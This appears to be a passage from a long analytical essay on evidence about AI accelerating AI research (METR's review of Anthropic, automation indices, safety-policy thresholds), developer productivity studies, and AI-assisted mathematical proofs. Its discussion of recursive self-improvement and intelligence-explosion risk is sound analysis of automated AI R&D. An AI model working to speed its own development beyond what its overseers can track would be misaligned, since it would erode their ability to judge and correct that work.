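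The agreement is weaker support than it looks. The figure of 12 comes from informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, which METR called very loose evidence. In controlled trials, developers have also misjudged how much AI helps them. Because Cotra's method squares its input, many plausible speed-ups would have produced an uplift within a factor of two of the staff's answer.

### A smaller estimate from lines of code

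Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated that the resulting gain in research was much smaller.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If it took about half of a researcher's time before AI, and output is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and all other work, then producing eight times as much code with the other work unchanged makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

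Kwa found that the uplift stays close to 2.8 whether extra code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would spend less time coding as AI made it faster. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding by a factor of at least 23, by his calculation, and that would leave them far more time to think. If extra code is a good substitute for other work, researchers would move most of their time into coding, and a much smaller gain in coding speed would explain the same output.

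The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for a factor of 1.8 lowers the uplift to about 2.1. Engineers also write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as minor features and extra tests, and some of the new code went into products that don't help research. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is 2.7-fold and the uplift is only 1.6. Kwa's final estimate of the uplift was about 2.5.

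Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse to Kwa's uncorrected figure of 2.8 gives an overall speed-up of about 1.3. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its progress. It is much less than METR found for October, but Kwa's figure covers an earlier period and leaves out any help with work other than coding. If Kwa and Cotra are both roughly right, either the uplift more than tripled in about five months or AI was already helping a great deal with other work.

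### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic has published a measure of how much of its AI research AI does, using levels of automation proposed by Epoch AI that are much like those for driverless cars. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works with no human involvement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached level 5.

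To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. A Claude rater might share the blind spots of the Claude whose work it judges, and written records may not show the thinking a person did before giving an instruction. The index would be more trustworthy if the researchers responsible for a sample of the tasks rated those tasks themselves.

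By Amdahl's law, the 26% figure by itself implies only a modest speedup. If those tasks used to take 26% of the time and now took none, while everything else stayed the same, researchers would be 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger gain has to come from the roughly 64% of the work on which people and Claude collaborate. If AI also made that part four times faster, researchers would be about 3.8 times as fast overall, and if it made that part ten times faster, about 6 times. A tenfold uplift would require AI to speed up the remaining 10% of the work too. This counts against Cotra's estimate, but not decisively, because the index may not weight tasks by the time they take and AI's role was growing quickly between August and October.

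The index's trend has attracted more attention than its level. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over to AI than the first ones. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

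Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace.

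METR, which also read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

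METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in its review of the corresponding report from February. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that a staff survey, a main part of Anthropic's case, provided little evidence for this. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and later concluded that this had happened.

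Mowshowitz notes that by September Anthropic was estimating a speed-up of at least 1.5. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had crossed the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

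### Google DeepMind's steadier trend

Google DeepMind also uses AI heavily, but in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

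The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term in a modest sense, to mean AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next systems. Even if AI is a major factor, progress may be no faster than before, because improvements may have become harder to find and the company might otherwise have slowed down.

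A moderate effect could also be hard to detect. If AI doubled the speed of Google DeepMind's researchers, Cotra's first two steps would give an overall speed-up of only about 1.2 times. METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and an index with that much uncertainty could easily miss such a small speed-up. "No significant speed-up" is therefore good evidence that overall progress at Google DeepMind has not doubled, but much weaker evidence that AI has not helped.

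The difference between the companies could have other explanations. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, so its later pace looks faster by comparison. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic gained from reasoning models later than OpenAI did, a company that adopted them early would show no second acceleration in 2026. The two companies also use different indices, and METR's estimates for Anthropic alone range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

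The difference may be real, however. Anthropic may have better coding models, or it may have reorganised its research around them sooner. The second explanation would fit the normal-technology view especially well, because it would mean that even AI companies with similar tools need time to learn how to use them. But it would also mean that Google DeepMind might speed up later without a breakthrough.

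Both companies have a stake in what they report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports that call. Google DeepMind's figures come from its own index. METR's access makes Anthropic's figure more credible, despite the redactions.

### The sceptics' arguments after METR's report

Narayanan had objected that, between delegating tasks to AI and an intelligence explosion, no step automatically leads to the next. The evidence from Google DeepMind supports him, because AI took over most of the coding there but overall progress did not measurably change.

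Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up even though AI had not fully automated any of the research tasks the company measured. Narayanan did not claim that this was impossible, but it makes his distinctions less reassuring, because a company can reach the next step before completing the current one. Still, a single doubling does not amount to an explosion, and METR's evidence does not establish a closed loop without people.

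In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that this feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. When he published the essay on September 27, before METR's assessment, he argued that there were no signs of acceleration.

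METR's assessment is evidence against that last claim, at least for Anthropic. It also surprised people with much shorter timelines than Naam's. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Naam's main claim is harder to test. He estimates that the feedback loop's present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 means that each gain in software produces another of equal size. On that simple reading, feedback makes progress at most a quarter faster, whereas METR's figures imply that AI has made it about 70% faster. Both figures can be right if AI recently became useful for many research tasks at once, because a sudden increase in research labour can speed up progress for a while even when the loop is weak. Progress would then slow again as the easier ideas ran out.

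Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, because AI is already better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. He has changed his mind less about whether an intelligence explosion would follow. That depends on how much research labour better AI supplies, how much extra labour adds to research when compute is limited, and how much additional research improves AI.

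Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in labour. METR's result is also evidence against the strongest form of the compute argument. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, as in the last column of the table, extra labour can at most double research effort, and the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1.5. METR's central estimate is above that limit, but its estimate from all developers' models is below it. Davidson adds that compute could still become a bottleneck a little later, which he had always considered the most plausible version of the argument.

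He also notes that if progress has accelerated and AI labour was not responsible, then research must be yielding more than people expected, for example because of reasoning models. That would strengthen the third link. He thinks the evidence for accelerating progress is real but inconclusive.

All of this is based on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. Much of AI research has neither. A researcher may get a clean result from an experiment and still not know what to try next, and a higher score on the index does not show that AI has become better at making that decision. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to train on, so scores on them can rise faster than general ability. Naam found that time horizons were more than 30 times as long on benchmarks as inside two AI companies, which suggests that the difference can be large.

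More data from the same index should help distinguish between the explanations. If Anthropic gained mainly from a one-time change in training, its scores should keep rising steadily at the new rate. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the scores should start rising faster again in 2027. But the index is becoming less reliable because models now solve most of the tasks in many of Anthropic's benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

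## Software engineering after AI began writing most of the code

Software engineering is the first occupation in which AI has taken over the central task. Snap's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 65% of the company's new code, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026). Developers now produce far more code but release only somewhat more software, and people don't seem to use new apps more than before. If AI's own capability were the main limit, finished software should have increased roughly in step with the code.

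### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-known early measurement found that AI made developers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects (whose code anyone can read) that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. Because they defined the tasks first, they could not appear faster with AI merely by producing longer code or splitting work into smaller pieces.

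Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast time savings of almost 40%.

Screen recordings showed developers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew things about them that nobody had written down. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well help with smaller or less familiar projects. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but the developers' mistake about their own speed matters because so much later evidence comes from asking people.

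### The follow-up and the survey

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

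One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 4%, plus one such 20-hour task. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, but if the developer holds back the long task, the trial measures a saving of only 4%. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The missing tasks therefore probably matter, although the data can't show how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models bring "material acceleration".

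Saving 18 hours on a task is worth less if nobody would have done the task by hand. Epoch AI says the engineers in its study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have built less, or something different, without AI. METR therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The two might differ when a researcher uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard that adds little to the project.

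On one version of the question, the median respondent estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown in the same period as the first estimate, though in different people. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

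### From code to releases

Records of what developers produce avoid the problem of self-reports. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

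| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which could explain the rise in commits. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the AI agents did.

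They explain the shrinking gains with a chain of stages. At each stage, people add their own effort to whatever arrives from the stage before. If that input grows by a factor of *G*, the stage's output grows by a factor of

$$\left(\theta\,G^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+1-\theta\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where θ is the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in input, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the input and human effort. The autocomplete results fit best when θ is 0.75 and σ is 0.25. With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise commits by only 32% and releases by 9%.

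Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, above that ceiling. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the model is highly simplified, but agents probably exceeded the ceiling because they also help with the later stages, which would mean the bottleneck has already begun to move.

Releases only measure developers' activity, so Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores to get closer to value for users. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. That increase doesn't prove that the extra apps were all useless. If the number of apps grew by half, as many as before would still have received at least ten ratings. People also have limited time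 for apps, and the data leave out software that companies build for themselves.

### Review and defects inside companies

Company records cover some of that missing software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies up to March 2026, comparing early adopters of AI tools with companies that adopted later or not at all. After companies adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished work items did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The items had not become larger either, judging by a model's estimates of how long they would take an engineer.

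Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it is added to the shared code. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. These findings suggest that quality suffered, or at least that reviewers had more to correct. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, had summarised an earlier version of the paper as showing that quality didn't seem to suffer.

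The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites similar evidence from Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. The increase in bugs per developer could simply reflect more code, but the increase in incidents per pull request is more worrying, even though larger pull requests could explain some of it.

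*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes one company whose engineers inherited about 241,000 lines of code that an earlier team had built with an AI agent. Many faults appeared only under real data and load. When agents tried to debug the company's databases, lack of access held them up more than poor reasoning did. A company can grant that access, but doing so is risky if the agent is unreliable.

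### Engineering jobs

Mass layoffs of engineers because of AI have been rare. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder credited AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, and its answer covered 46 of roughly 25,000 lost jobs. Companies may under-report automation as a cause, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede.

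Slower hiring is a more likely effect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of US coders was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI. The economists' study doesn't count people who became self-employed. Chen and Stratton found no significant job losses after companies adopted agents, but their estimate for engineering is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

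Younger engineers have fared worse. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that US software listings had risen 15% while young developers' employment had fallen 20%. Senior and AI-related jobs led the recovery in listings. A month later, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) found that demand for engineers at technology companies had stalled.

TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that cheaper software can also create jobs. If engineers became twice as productive and the price of software halved, a tripling of software purchases would increase the number of engineering jobs by 50%. If purchases rose by only 50%, a quarter of the jobs would disappear.

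### The work between tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI takes over tasks that someone can specify and delegate, while people keep the work before, after and between those tasks. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering the result. AI has greatly shortened execution. Deciding still requires people to weigh what users need, what the organisation wants and what regulators allow. Delivering means testing the software, maintaining it and answering for its failures. Both require engineers to have a deep understanding of the code and the business.

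Writing code was never most of the job for many engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite studies that put it at 9% to 61% of developers' time, so by Amdahl's law instant coding would make developers 1.1 to 2.6 times as productive. They also cite Demirer and colleagues, but compare the eightfold rise in code from interactive agents with the 30% rise in releases from all tools. The figures for interactive agents are 8.4 times the code and 20% more releases, which support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument slightly better.

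Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still have to make decisions even as AI improves. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use AI to make it, so that decision no longer gives a company an advantage and people move on to harder ones. They predict that perfect, instant execution would change little from here, and that demand for software engineers might well grow.

The argument about delivery is weaker. They say that a lack of capability is not why AI has not taken over this work, but also that teams have to test and understand their code because today's AI is so unreliable, and reliability is partly a capability. They reply that society can keep people accountable through law and shared norms even if the technical barriers disappear. That could preserve human responsibility without preserving many jobs, since one engineer can answer for far more code if it rarely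 fails.

### Why the gaps might close

On the fast view, many of these gaps exist because AI handles only short pieces of work. Someone has to choose each bug for an agent that fixes one at a time, but an agent that runs a three-month project makes most of those choices itself. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated, a horizon of one working day will grow to about three months in two years. The more than 30-fold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and AI companies' own work would then mean a delay of about 20 months, which is long for a company planning its hiring but short compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

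Demirer and colleagues also think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over later stages of development. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do only because AI isn't yet good at them. Among the first users of Claude Code, the gain in commits grew sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. But commits come early in development, so this doesn't show that better models also speed up releases.

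Organisations have also had little time to adjust. Coding agents became widely available in February 2025, 13 months before Chen and Stratton's data end. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas notes that tasks AI doesn't help with may even take longer until companies redesign their workflows. A company might, for example, let AI review routine changes and have its engineers review only the risky ones. Anthropic has had more reason than most to reorganise and may show what is possible, but Kwa (2026) estimated the gain for its researchers with a model, not by counting finished work. The lack of time to adjust also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they count the pace of organisational change as an external bottleneck.

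### What each side should expect by the end of 2028

If the fast view is right, the number of releases and finished projects should start catching up with the amount of code written. Companies should need less human review for each change without having more failures, and agents should begin to choose what to build as well as build it. Lifland and colleagues consider it about as likely as not that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, some software companies should be running large products with very few engineers by the end of 2028.

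If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the amount of code will probably keep growing much faster than the amount of useful software, with engineers spending more of their time on specifications, review and supervision. Companies that cut back on human checking will probably suffer enough failures to reverse course. People without engineering skills will probably still struggle to build and maintain important software, however well AI writes code.

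Total employment is a poor test because it could rise or fall for a while under either view. Cheaper software could increase hiring even as AI takes over more of the work, and a weak economy could reduce hiring even if AI stopped improving. Better measures would be how much code companies release without human review, how often it fails and whether customers use the software. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps in the evidence.

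## Machine-checked mathematics and open-ended research

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, whereas automated software tests can't cover everything users might do. Mathematicians also need neither a laboratory nor customers, so their research has almost no external bottleneck. If internal capability is the main limit on AI progress, AI should improve fastest in mathematics. Language models first solved a somewhat famous open problem in May 2026, and six months later AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous one of all. AI has done much worse in research whose results no program can check.

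### How Lean checks a proof

Many of these results were checked with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained that Lean translates a proof into the basic axioms of mathematics and checks that everything follows from them. *The Math Is Haunted* (overreacted) begins with a theorem that 2 = 2. The user types the theorem's name, then its statement, then its proof, and can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. People can build on one another's theorems, many of which are in a shared library called Mathlib.

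A small program called the kernel does the final check. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how the proof was found. Readers therefore don't have to trust the author, whether human or AI.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch worries about this more than about bugs in Lean. The risk of a mismatch is small for a famous conjecture that experts have already put into Mathlib, and larger for work that introduces new concepts.

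Writing proofs in Lean, a proof checker, used to be very slow. In 2024 Buzzard started a community project, planned to last several years, to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Claude produced a complete version in 11 days, working largely by itself, according to Anthropic. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians already had a proof on paper, so this was mostly translation, but it removed much of the labor of using Lean.

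### What instant checking makes possible

The trial-and-error training behind reasoning models works only if developers can tell success from failure. With Lean, they can give a model a theorem, let it attempt many proofs, and reward those that Lean's kernel accepts. Nobody has to grade the proofs, and a convincing but wrong proof earns no reward.

A checker also makes it worthwhile to try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

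$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 5,000, and the kernel will identify it. If the kernel were replaced by a reviewer who accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones, the reviewer would accept about five correct proofs and 250 wrong ones from those 5,000 attempts. Only 2% of the accepted proofs would be correct, so the output would be nearly useless even though the model is just as capable.

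Long arguments benefit even more. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the whole proof without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. If the checker rejects each wrong step at once and the model tries that step again, it needs only about 1,010 attempts at individual steps. In mathematics, a checker therefore largely solves the problem of occasional errors that makes AI agents unreliable elsewhere. But a valid step may not bring the proof any closer to completion, and the checker can't identify which steps will.

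### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) is the estimate, the hypothesis implies that for *x* above about 2,700

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

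There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and by this formula the estimate is off by at most 1.1 million.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

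The work began with one of the AI proofs in a large collection that OpenAI, a rival company, released on October 6. In that proof, Alpöge recognised a weaker version of an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had used his argument to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which finite number systems replace the whole numbers. To put an upper limit on *N*, the number of solutions to an equation, he constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, with each zero repeated *m* times. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*, a limit that tightens as *m* increases.

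Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. A zero repeats where a function's derivative is also zero, and nobody had a useful way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. They tried to imitate repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to *X* the chain should have about √*X* links, or a thousand links when *X* is a million. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians.

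He wrote that he had little mastery of the advanced theory needed for the later steps, where Claude "far outpaced me". His timeline runs from October 6 to November 16, less than six weeks. Nobody knows whether Claude could have found the proof without him. Claude had failed in August, which suggests that his direction mattered, but it may also have improved since then, and OpenAI's results had supplied a new idea.

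Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, because the prose version was more than 250,000 pages long. The Lean version has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the expert-vetted statement already in Mathlib. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of these kernels have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

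Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent kernel found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind them.

The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had also been working on a proof, without AI. His draft is more than 900 pages long and, by his own account, far from ready. It is far shorter than Alpöge's proof, which no person could read in a lifetime, but it is in ordinary prose, so other mathematicians have to work through it by hand. Computers checked Alpöge's proof before mathematicians had finished reading Masullo's.

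### Solving a problem and understanding it

Even Alpöge cannot yet explain his proof from beginning to end. Two months before the proof's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and his fellow signatories accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. If they are right, mathematics does have an external bottleneck, which is how fast people can absorb new ideas.

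AI can ease that bottleneck too. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a 76,000-line version of the proof that they had written with Claude, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of traditional number theory, though it leaves 13 required claims unproved. Gasarch expects people to produce enlightening accounts of the year's AI proofs but thinks this will take time.

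How much the delay matters depends on what the proofs are for. Mathematicians who want insight have to wait for a good explanation. Another AI system can use the theorem immediately, and Alpöge built on OpenAI's result within weeks of its release. Progress in AI could therefore continue even if human understanding fell far behind, but people would find it harder to judge where the work was going.

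### An algorithm found without human input

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is clearer evidence of what AI can do by itself. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its *n* variables to true or false. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* above zero. Researchers then used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

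Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved it. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to present it more clearly. An OpenAI model reached a similar result independently. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, for a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, as

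$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

As *n* grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*, which contradicts the hypothesis. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Ignoring the unknown constant, it only halves as the number of variables grows from a million to 10¹⁰⁰, far more than any computer could store. The discovery changes what researchers believe about computation but probably won't make any practical program faster. Fortnow adds that it gives no new results for other well-known hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

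People understood this result much sooner than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two researchers posted simpler versions within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

### The forecast about new science

Kapoor and colleagues expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and both sides signed that forecast. If theoretical computer science counts as science, the forecast proved wrong more than two years early. Although people posed the question and built the model, human scientists also work on questions that others have posed. The forecast may have been about the natural sciences, but the signatories made no exception for mathematics.

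Other forecasters were surprised too. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A group of superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the expected date for the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement, though many users there rarely update their forecasts.

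Famous successes can give a misleading picture if AI happens to solve only the problems that suit it. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the Riemann hypothesis rules this out, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That is a good reply for one problem, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI behind OpenAI's October collection solved under 10% of the major open problems it was given. It solved 372, so it must have tried more than 3,700.

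P versus NP, the most important problem in theoretical computer science, also remains open. The question is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solution they can quickly check. After the Riemann proof, prediction markets put the chance that somebody will resolve it before 2028 at more than 50%. Mowshowitz called that an overreaction, and Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), doubts that AI will settle the question soon.

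AI's ability still limits what it can do in mathematics, but that ability has improved much faster than either side expected. This supports the fast view's claim that ability can improve very quickly. It is not strong evidence against the normal-technology view, because the outside constraints central to that view hardly exist in mathematics.

### Research without a checker

Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do the everyday work of a research organisation. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. The AI failed every task, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger set of tasks from the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Staff graded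 the output by hand against the standard they expect from colleagues. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%.

A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. An average of 82% is less useful than it sounds if an expert still has to find and fix the other 18% of every piece of work.

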